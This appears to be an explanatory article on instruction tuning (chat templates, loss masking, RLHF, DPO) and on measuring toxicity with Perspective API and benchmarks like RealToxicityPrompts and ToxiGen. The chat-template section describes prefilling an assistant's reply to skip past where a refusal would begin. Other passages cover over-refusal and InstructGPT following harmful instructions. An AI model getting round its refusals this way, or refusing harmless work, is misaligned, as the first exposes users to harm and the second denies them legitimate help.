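# Instruction tuning and its effect on toxicity, harmlessness and ability in language models

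## How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning is supervised training of a language model on written requests paired with good responses. It follows pretraining, the long and costly phase that sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts text from a very large collection of documents. Instruction tuning turns the pretrained model, which continues documents, into one that answers people. Almost every chat assistant has gone through it.

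The same training also changes how often a model produces toxic text, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language, and which requests it refuses. It can raise or lower scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Developers want to make a model helpful and harmless without reducing its ability. A harmless model's responses neither hurt people nor help anyone hurt them. It is hard to establish how far supervised training achieves this by itself, mainly because developers usually train the model further afterward.

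A *base model* has only been pretrained. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model after instruction tuning. *Preference training* comes later and uses judgements of which response to a request is better. Usage varies. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) count reinforcement learning from feedback as a form of instruction tuning, though they study only the supervised form. Reserving the term "instruction tuning" for supervised training makes it easier to say which training caused which change.

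### What a base model does with a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. This procedure handles a request like any other text, so a base model continues a question as if it were the opening of a document. The likely continuation depends on the sort of document in which such a question usually appears.

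That continuation is often an answer, but it is also often something else. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight base model from 2020. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments. Another prompt showed a short program and asked what a list in it was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, without indicating which was right. Both outputs are plausible continuations, since writing assignments tend to come in lists and questions about code appear in exams.

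The researchers picked these prompts to make the point, and they add that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. So the base model already had much of the ability, but a bare request brought it out unreliably. A better prompt helps. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a request, and raters clearly preferred GPT-3's outputs with the winning text to those without it. Any comparison between a base model and its tuned version therefore depends on how the base model is prompted, and a careless prompt can make tuning look more powerful than it is.

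### Collecting the pairs

Instruction tuning starts with a set of requests and responses. Wang and colleagues trained models on twelve public datasets and sorted the datasets by origin. Some, such as Flan V2, come from academic language tasks. Researchers converted these by writing an instruction around each item, so that a label such as "positive" becomes the answer to a question about a film review. People can also write the pairs from scratch, as they did for the 15,011 pairs in Dolly. The cheapest method is to have another model write the responses, as with Alpaca, which consists of 52,002 examples from OpenAI's Davinci-003.

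The source of the training examples affects the style the new model learns. Converted academic tasks mostly have short answers, and the average response in Flan V2 is about a third as long as in Dolly. Responses in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with various chatbots and shared, are on average more than eleven times as long as those in Flan V2.

Instruction tuning teaches a model to refuse requests only if the training data includes refusals. Developers add these through *safety examples*, which pair harmful or sensitive requests with safe responses. The report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the chip maker Nvidia wrote them for one of its open models. For each prompt, small classifiers and stored information about the prompt determine the type of response, which might point to a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the innocent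 part of a request and ignore a malicious instruction hidden in it. A model then writes brief reasoning about why the request is sensitive, followed by a final response consistent with that reasoning. Another classifier screens out unsafe responses. Some of the prompts are meant to provoke *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Nvidia thus made the main decisions about what the model should decline before training began, and the model learns those decisions from the examples.

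### Marking the speakers

A language model takes one sequence of tokens, so a conversation must be written as a single sequence that still shows who is speaking. A *chat template* is a fixed format that does this by putting special marker tokens around each message. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and another ends the response. When the model is in use, the software stops generating as soon as the model produces the end marker.

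Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation stresses that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens. The template supplies a context in which a reply is the likely continuation. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message. The markers can differ even between models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and Hugging Face warns of drastically worse performance if a user mixes them up. A user can also write the first words of the response, and the model will continue from there. This helps to produce a particular output format, but it also lets the user get past the point where a refusal would normally begin.

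### Computing the loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts the desired response. At each position in the sequence the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero for a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Instruction tuning counts only the positions that belong to the response. Wang and colleagues' formula amounts to this:

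L = − Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given all the earlier tokens. The *mask* mⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant response and 0 if it belongs to a request. The model still uses the request to predict the response, but it is not trained to predict the request itself.

Suppose the request is "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the response is "The sun." The calculation below treats the response as three tokens with made-up probabilities and omits the end marker.

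| Response token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| sun | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Mean | | 1.46 | | 0.23 |

The probability of the entire response is the product of these three probabilities, so it rises from 0.0125 (1 in 80) to about 0.5 (1 in 2). To raise it, the training software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

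Because the mask excludes the request from the loss, a safety example can contain an abusive request without training the model to write such requests. The loss directly raises only the probability of the response in the dataset. It has no term for bad responses, which become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. Supervised training can therefore show a model what a good refusal looks like, but it cannot directly mark a particular toxic reply as wrong.

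Masking the loss on everything except assistant tokens remains standard. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes this approach. Some developers mask more of the conversation. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia built long conversations in which some earlier assistant turns were deliberately mediocre, and computed the loss only on the final response. This was meant to teach the model to recover from mediocre turns without learning to produce them.

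How the loss is averaged also matters. Wang and colleagues' formula is a sum. Nvidia began the supervised training of Nemotron 3 Super by averaging over all response tokens in a batch, then switched to averaging within each conversation and then across conversations. In a batch with a 30-token refusal and a 2,970-token worked solution, the refusal carries 1% of the weight under token averaging and half under conversation averaging. Nvidia switched because the model had got worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. *Nemotron 3 Super* does not tie the change to refusals, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The number of safety examples in a dataset is therefore at best a rough guide to how much they influence the model.

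### Updating all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight it trains. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less memory. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two long, thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so there are only 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many.

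The loss is the same as before, but training can make a smaller range of changes, since a correction of rank 8 can alter W along only eight directions. That is enough for many purposes, and it lets people run experiments on a single graphics card. Because of this restriction, results may not carry over exactly from LoRA training to full training, or from full training to LoRA.

### From FLAN to InstructGPT

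*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced the term "instruction tuning". It describes FLAN, a base model with 137 billion weights that was further trained on more than 60 academic datasets rewritten as instructions. FLAN was then tested on types of task that were not in its training data. Without worked examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In the same year, Sanh and colleagues applied the idea to a different set of tasks, with differently worded instructions, to train T0.

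This early work aimed to get models to do new tasks on request. It had little to do with harmlessness, and the tasks were not much like what people ask of an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues later trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, using about a million examples from each, and compared the results with their own InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explain this by noting that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

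InstructGPT set the pattern that most later assistants follow. About 40 contractors wrote responses to prompts, some of which they wrote themselves and some of which came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI trained a model on roughly 13,000 of these prompts and their responses, going through the data 16 times, and called the result the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass, but further passes kept improving the ratings people gave the model's responses.

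For the next stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score r. For each pair of responses, the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the reward model in effect gives the preferred response a 50% chance of being the better one. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the figure is 88%.

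In the last stage, the SFT model generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the SFT model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the original SFT model. The final version also mixed in some pretraining text to recover some of the performance on academic tests that the model had lost during reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

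Supervised fine-tuning took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. Supervised fine-tuning at the same size took 4.9, or about 0.13 percent as much. The final InstructGPT model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, took 60. Raters rated the supervised model higher than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its best prompt, and rated the model trained with reinforcement learning higher still.

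While producing InstructGPT's training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when judging the final models. Ouyang and colleagues concede that InstructGPT follows the user's instruction in most cases, even when this could lead to real harm. The reductions in toxicity they report came when the prompt asked for respectful text. A dataset can teach a model to follow instructions without teaching it to decline harmful ones.

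### Where supervised tuning sits now

Supervised training is still the first stage after pretraining, but more training now follows it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent example in detail, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Olmo 3 Instruct went through supervised training, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

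DPO has the same aim as RLHF but takes fewer steps. It adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO needs no separate reward model and does not require the model to generate new responses during training. The reinforcement learning stage relies largely on verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

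The supervised dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct has 2,152,112 prompts. Three of its component datasets concern safety (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak), and they supply 110,295 of those prompts, or 5.1%. The same three supply 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts in the preference dataset used for DPO, or 10.3%. Because both stages include safety data, a change in refusals between the base model and the finished one could come from either.

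In many of those DPO pairs, the "preferred" response is simply the one from the larger model. The Olmo team took one response from a model with 32 billion weights and the other from a model with 0.6 billion.

Nvidia's pipelines are longer. Nemotron 3 Ultra's supervised data included about 135,000 safety examples, with about 45,000 in English and 15,000 in each of six other languages. Its reinforcement learning tasks also covered safety. The model then learned from more than ten specialised teacher models, which scored each token of its outputs. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), the newer Super model was trained in a similar way. Its supervised safety data was largely the same, with additions on demographic bias and on hazardous knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

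The effect of instruction tuning is hard to isolate in released models, because most models labelled "instruct" or "chat" have also had preference training, reinforcement learning, or both. Comparing such a model with its base model measures the combined effect of every training stage between them. If the released model is less toxic, supervised tuning may account for all of the reduction or very little of it.

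Some base models are now trained on instruction data too. The Olmo team deliberately added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining, and Nvidia mixed examples in the style of supervised training into the last phase of pretraining for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both developers still call the result a base model. A comparison that starts from such a model probably understates the effect of instruction data, since some of that effect is already present.

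Preference judgements can also influence models that have had only supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its score from the reward model, so human rankings helped decide which one they kept. The responses in Alpaca's training data came from a model that OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, and a model that learns to imitate those responses acquires some of the effects of that training.

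The best remedy is to compare versions of one model saved after each stage, which the Olmo release makes possible. These comparisons still need some care, because the supervised training of Olmo 3 Instruct started from a sister model rather than the base model. The sister model had already been through supervised training on long step-by-step reasoning, and Ettinger and colleagues started from it because they found that doing so raised the average score on their tests by 3.3 points.

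## How toxicity is measured

To find out whether tuning made a model less toxic, researchers compare how many of its outputs are toxic before and after. Reading every output is slow and unpleasant, so most studies use a *toxicity classifier*, a program that scores how toxic a text is, usually between 0 and 1. For most of the past decade the standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free online service. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

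### What a toxicity score means

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective was trained to recognise toxicity from comments that people had labelled. Its score measures how closely a comment resembles ones that people called toxic, according to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but most studies of language models use only the general score.

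Toxicity in this sense is much narrower than harmfulness. If someone asks a model how to poison a neighbour, a courteous and accurate answer would get a low toxicity score, although it could lead to a death. A polite refusal or an empty reply would also score low. A refusal that insulted the user would score high, although it gives no dangerous help. A model can therefore reach nearly zero toxicity by refusing everything or by answering every dangerous request politely.

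Perspective scores a text without its context, so "Yes, exactly" gets the same score whether it follows a remark about the weather or a hateful remark about immigrants. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) add in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. That is roughly 80 English words, and chat models often write several hundred.

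Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher score means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. They treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, far more than in ordinary writing.

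In Jigsaw's balanced dataset, about nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 should be toxic. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, and its toxic and non-toxic outputs otherwise resemble those in the dataset, then an output scoring 0.9 has only about a 16% probability of being toxic (odds of 9 × (2/98), or about 0.18 to 1). The probability falls because a much larger share of the texts are non-toxic, even though the classifier works as well as before.

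### RealToxicityPrompts

The most widely used test of toxic output is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores the continuations without the prompt.

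About 22,000 of the prompts score as toxic (0.5 or more) and about 77,000 do not, and studies usually report the two groups separately. Each prompt is the first half of a sentence, and half of the full sentences scored as toxic. At least 28,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, therefore come from sentences that scored as toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that some innocuous prompts made every model they tested produce toxic text, and that these prompts often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

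RealToxicityPrompts reports two figures for each model. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.87 on toxic prompts.

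GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 means that half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25, so the share of continuations that were toxic could be much lower. HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests, uses a simpler main measure, the *toxic fraction*, which is the share of all continuations that score as toxic. Suppose each of a model's continuations has a 2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the model would have a toxicity probability of about 40% and a toxic fraction of about 2%.

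The number of continuations therefore has a large effect on the result:

| Continuations per prompt | Chance of at least one toxic continuation, at 2% each | At 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 40% | 12% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |

HELM draws only five continuations per prompt, so its toxicity probabilities should be much lower than those of Gehman and colleagues for the same model. A model with a toxic fraction of 0.5% has about the same toxicity probability over 100 continuations as a model with a toxic fraction of 2% has over 25.

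Real prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke, so the toxic fraction alone does not determine the toxicity probability. In the extreme case, 2% of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do. The toxic fraction is still 2%, but the toxicity probability is now also 2%. This complicates comparisons before and after tuning, because if tuning makes a model's 25 continuations of each prompt more alike, its toxicity probability can fall while its toxic fraction stays the same.

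Another problem with the test is that people do not send chatbots half a sentence to complete, as Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) point out in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*. A base model will continue the sentence, whereas a tuned model that receives it as a user's message may ask what the user wants. That reply will score as non-toxic, but it reveals little about what the model would write if someone asked for an angry speech.

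### ToxiGen and tests of compliance

Much of the toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts is explicit. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) was designed to cover prejudice in polite language. It contains 274,186 statements generated by GPT-3 about 13 minority groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. The researchers collected hateful and neutral examples for each group, put some of them in a prompt, and let GPT-3 continue the list. About half of the statements are meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no slurs or swearing.

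A method called ALICE generated 14,174 of the statements, choosing words by weighting GPT-3's probabilities and a toxicity classifier's equally. ALICE favoured wording that the classifier would pass as harmless when the examples in the prompt were hateful, and wording that the classifier would wrongly flag as toxic when they were neutral.

The toxic and benign labels describe the examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 did not always generate a statement of the same kind. In a sample of 792 statements, raters judged only 30.2% harmful. All three raters chose the same category (toxic, non-toxic or ambiguous) for 55% of statements.

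Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen to improve classifiers, but other researchers have since adapted it in more than one way to test language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model with the openings of statements and examines how it completes them. Luong and colleagues describe a version for chat models that supplies seven statements and asks for an answer in a similar style. A model might refuse that request but still complete the opening of a statement, so ToxiGen results in two papers may come from quite different tests.

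Neither dataset measures whether a model will help someone do harm, so researchers test this by sending it harmful requests and judging whether it complies. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines several collections of such requests, including 100 from SimpleSafetyTests, 321 from HarmBench, and Anthropic's published set of 38,961 attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A second language model rates how harmful each response is. Polite instructions for a crime should count as harmful on these tests, and a refusal as safe. A model that refused everything would score very well, so the suite also includes XSTest, which mixes in safe requests that a model should answer.

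A toxicity test alone would have shown that InstructGPT produced less toxic text, but not that it still usually followed harmful instructions.

### Where the classifier goes wrong

Gehman and colleagues' own judgements matched Perspective's on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, a different kind of text from a language model's output. The 20-token limit also adds errors. Welbl and colleagues point out that it can cut a word short and leave a fragment such as "ass", which may trigger the classifier. In their tests, longer continuations tended to improve agreement with human raters.

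DeepMind's main experiment tested how the classifier's accuracy changes as a model becomes less toxic. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried three ways of making it less toxic: removing training documents with high Perspective scores, rejecting toxic outputs with a separate classifier, and steering the model's internal activity during generation. Keeping only the least toxic 22% of documents and also rejecting toxic outputs cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

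Human raters also found the treated models less toxic, and their average ratings broadly tracked Perspective's. But after the strongest treatments, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Part of this result is to be expected, because as true toxicity falls, false positives make up a growing share of what the classifier flags. This probably applies to modern chat models, which seldom write anything abusive unprompted. If the fraction of outputs flagged as toxic falls from 20% to 5%, the improvement is probably real, but a fall from 0.4% to 0.2% could come entirely from a change in the number of false positives.

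Classifiers also tend to mislabel harmless text by or about minority groups as toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace such errors to two sources. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so the names of minority groups appear often in toxic comments and the classifier learns to associate the two. Raters who do not know African American English also often mistake it for abuse. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Using such a classifier to make a language model less toxic can reduce the model's ability to write about minority groups.

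Welbl and colleagues measured how far dialect can distort a toxicity test by prompting their untreated model with tweets. Measured with Perspective, the model's toxicity probability was 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after tweets in English associated with white speakers. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. The human ratings did not confirm the gap found with Perspective, though with only 100 samples for each dialect they could have missed a modest difference.

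Classifiers also miss hate that avoids the usual words. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested two classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on ToxiGen statements that people had checked. They measured how often each classifier ranked a random toxic statement above a random benign one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both scored 0.57. Further training on ToxiGen raised their scores to 0.96 and 0.93, but on three datasets of human-written text the retrained classifiers scored only 0.54 to 0.71.

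Human judgement is the obvious check on these measures, but it is inconsistent too. Welbl and colleagues found agreement of 0.49 among their raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and described this as fair and in line with earlier work.

### Silent changes and the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw periodically retrained Perspective, partly to correct its biases, and often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. Gehman and colleagues had counted 21,744 toxic prompts in 2020, but the count fell to 11,676 when the same texts were rescored in February 2023. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

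Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of all 37 models in HELM, which had been running for only about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed. If a paper takes a base model's score from an older publication and scores the tuned model afresh, the tuned model may therefore look less toxic simply because Perspective has become more lenient.

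Rescoring only the continuations causes a further error. Many prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer do, so the old "toxic" group includes milder prompts, and models appear less toxic on it than they would on a group selected by current scores.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to falling demand for a standalone tool and the company's move to other problems, and offers no help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old score or add a new model to an old comparison.

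Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Their most serious criticism is of using Perspective for both. If developers filter a training set with Perspective, the model will learn from little of the text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. The filter's errors will therefore tend to improve the model's score when Perspective is also used to evaluate it, and the evaluation cannot reveal those errors. Welbl and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using a different classifier to reject outputs, although they filtered the training data with Perspective.

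Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026, and published the results so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective on the same texts. The collection includes RealToxicityPrompts and most of the Alpaca instruction dataset. It cannot provide Perspective scores for new model outputs.

They also list ten requirements for a successor. Among other things, it should have numbered versions, state exactly what it measures, take account of who is speaking to whom, publish its training data, and be independent of the models it grades. Its score should reflect how much people agree that a text is toxic. They propose that three academic associations set up a permanent working group, and they ask Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gives raters.

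No existing tool meets the requirements in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that users call. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the user define harmful content in a prompt, so results depend on wording that papers may not report. *Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper and does not test these tools against its requirements. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors published about their tools.

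For now, some researchers recommend human labels where possible, together with a classifier whose weights are public. Public weights solve the problem of unannounced changes to the classifier, since anyone can keep a copy and rerun it, but they don't reduce its bias.

### Which comparisons remain valid

Two toxicity figures are comparable if they come from the same classifier version, prompts, number of continuations, temperature and length limit. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so all 25 continuations of a prompt are normally identical and the toxicity probability equals the toxic fraction. Higher temperatures produce more varied text, so rare toxic continuations are more likely to appear.

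The choice of prompts can reverse the ranking of two models. On a set of ToxiGen prompts, Luong and colleagues measured a toxicity of 11.8 for Llama2-7B-Chat and 8.3 for Orca2-7B. On prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, selected because they drew toxic replies, Llama2-7B-Chat scored 23.0 and Orca2-7B scored 41.8.

Perspective never published version numbers, so researchers have to identify versions by the date of scoring. A study that scored a base model and its tuned version at the same time, under the same settings, is still good evidence about the difference between them, but its absolute scores are of little use for comparison with another study's. If researchers have released the model outputs, others can rescore them with an open classifier, which is the only way to include older models in new comparisons after Perspective's closure.

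Even when a model is tested under identical settings before and after tuning, the classifier's errors do not always cancel out. The tuned model might refuse to insult gay people, and a classifier that reacts to the word "gay" in the refusal could count it as toxic. Tuning can also replace open abuse with politely worded prejudice, which the same classifier would miss. To detect either problem, people need to read a sample of outputs from both models, including some that the classifier rated non-toxic.

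## Released models compared before and after tuning

The most direct way to see what tuning did is to give the base model and its tuned version the same prompts and score both sets of outputs with the same classifier. Anyone can do this with open models, since companies such as Meta and Google publish the weights of both versions. In most of these comparisons the tuned version is less toxic, but the size of the drop varies widely. "Tuned" here covers everything the developer did after pretraining, which for most of these models includes preference training.

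### Four pairs of open models

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared two generations of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemma, all with 2 to 8 billion weights. They used 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, and another thousand came from the same dataset but had severe toxicity scores above 0.75. The other 400 came from a fairness benchmark, with 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, at temperature 0.

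The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained to detect hate speech, defined as abuse aimed at people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation. This is narrower than Perspective's definition of toxicity, because general swearing should not count. The table gives the percentage of outputs that scored above 0.5, first for the base model and then for the tuned one. The last column combines the four sets of 100.

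| Model | All 2,400 prompts | Severe (1,000) | Random (1,000) | Group prompts (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 → 6.3 | 15.2 → 7.8 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 → 4.1 | 14.0 → 7.2 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 6.5 → 4.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 → 1.1 | 8.7 → 1.5 | 1.3 → 0.5 | 4.8 → 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 → 0.6 | 10.4 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 0.2 | 9.8 → 0.5 |

Overall toxicity fell for all four models, and most for Gemma-2-2B, from about 158 toxic outputs to about 15. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, as the paper discloses.)

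Llama-2's improvement came entirely from the severe prompts, where toxic outputs fell from 152 before tuning to 78 after. On the other 1,400 prompts, they rose from 68 to 72. A study that used only the random prompts would have reported a slight rise. The overall percentage therefore depends heavily on the decision to make over 40% of the test prompts severe, and it does not estimate how often users would see toxic outputs.

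On the gender prompts, Llama-2's rate rose from 7% to 15%. With 100 prompts, that is eight more flagged outputs, which could be chance. Llama-3.1's rise on the religion prompts, from 4% to 9%, is even weaker evidence. Some of the extra flags could also be false positives on refusals that name the group. Hawkins and colleagues report no human ratings to check this.

They tested each overall difference with a Bayesian model of the raw classifier scores and found a credible reduction for all four pairs. The model uses a t-distribution, which gives little weight to outliers. Since over 90% of outputs fell below the threshold, the test probably reflects small shifts among ordinary outputs more than changes in the number of toxic ones. The counts in the table are better evidence of changes in the number of toxic outputs.

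### Larger drops with Perspective

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested two pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took their prompts from DecodingTrust, which tests the trustworthiness of chat models and has separate sets of toxic and non-toxic prompts. They scored the outputs with Perspective.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
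|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

Tuning removed most of the toxicity that followed harmless prompts but a much smaller share of the toxicity that followed toxic prompts. The tuned Llama model still produced toxic text for nearly two thirds of the toxic prompts.

The paper wrongly describes "toxicity probability" as an average score. For the base Llama model on toxic prompts, the table gives a toxicity probability of 98.75% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The figures make sense if the term has its usual meaning, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The paper's description of its method does not give the number of continuations per prompt, so readers can't convert these figures into a rate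 per output.

Another test from the same year is less favourable to tuned models. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, prompted four of them with material from ToxiGen and counted an output as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. The toxic share was 39.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 38.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 37.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 33.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Tuned models can therefore still produce a lot of toxic text when the prompts are chosen to draw it out, but the test included no base models, so it does not show whether tuning raised or lowered the rate.

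Zhang, Jiang and Zou included a base model in a test of whether models can recognise toxicity. Base Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labelled 53% of ToxiGen's non-toxic sentences as toxic, compared with 1% for the tuned version, and neither missed any toxic ones. Part of that gap may only reflect the base model's difficulty with answering questions at all. Although the tuned model could tell toxic sentences from harmless ones almost perfectly, it produced toxic text in 39.5% of cases.

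### Why the levels do not match

All three studies tested the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and their figures for it range from 1% to 63%:

| Study | Prompts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts, random | Hate speech classifier, share of outputs | 1.0% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts, severe | Hate speech classifier, share of outputs | 7.2% |
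| Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu | DecodingTrust, non-toxic | Perspective, toxicity probability | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu | DecodingTrust, toxic | Perspective, toxicity probability | 62.8% |
| Zhang, Jiang and Zou | ToxiGen | Perspective, share of outputs | 39.5% |

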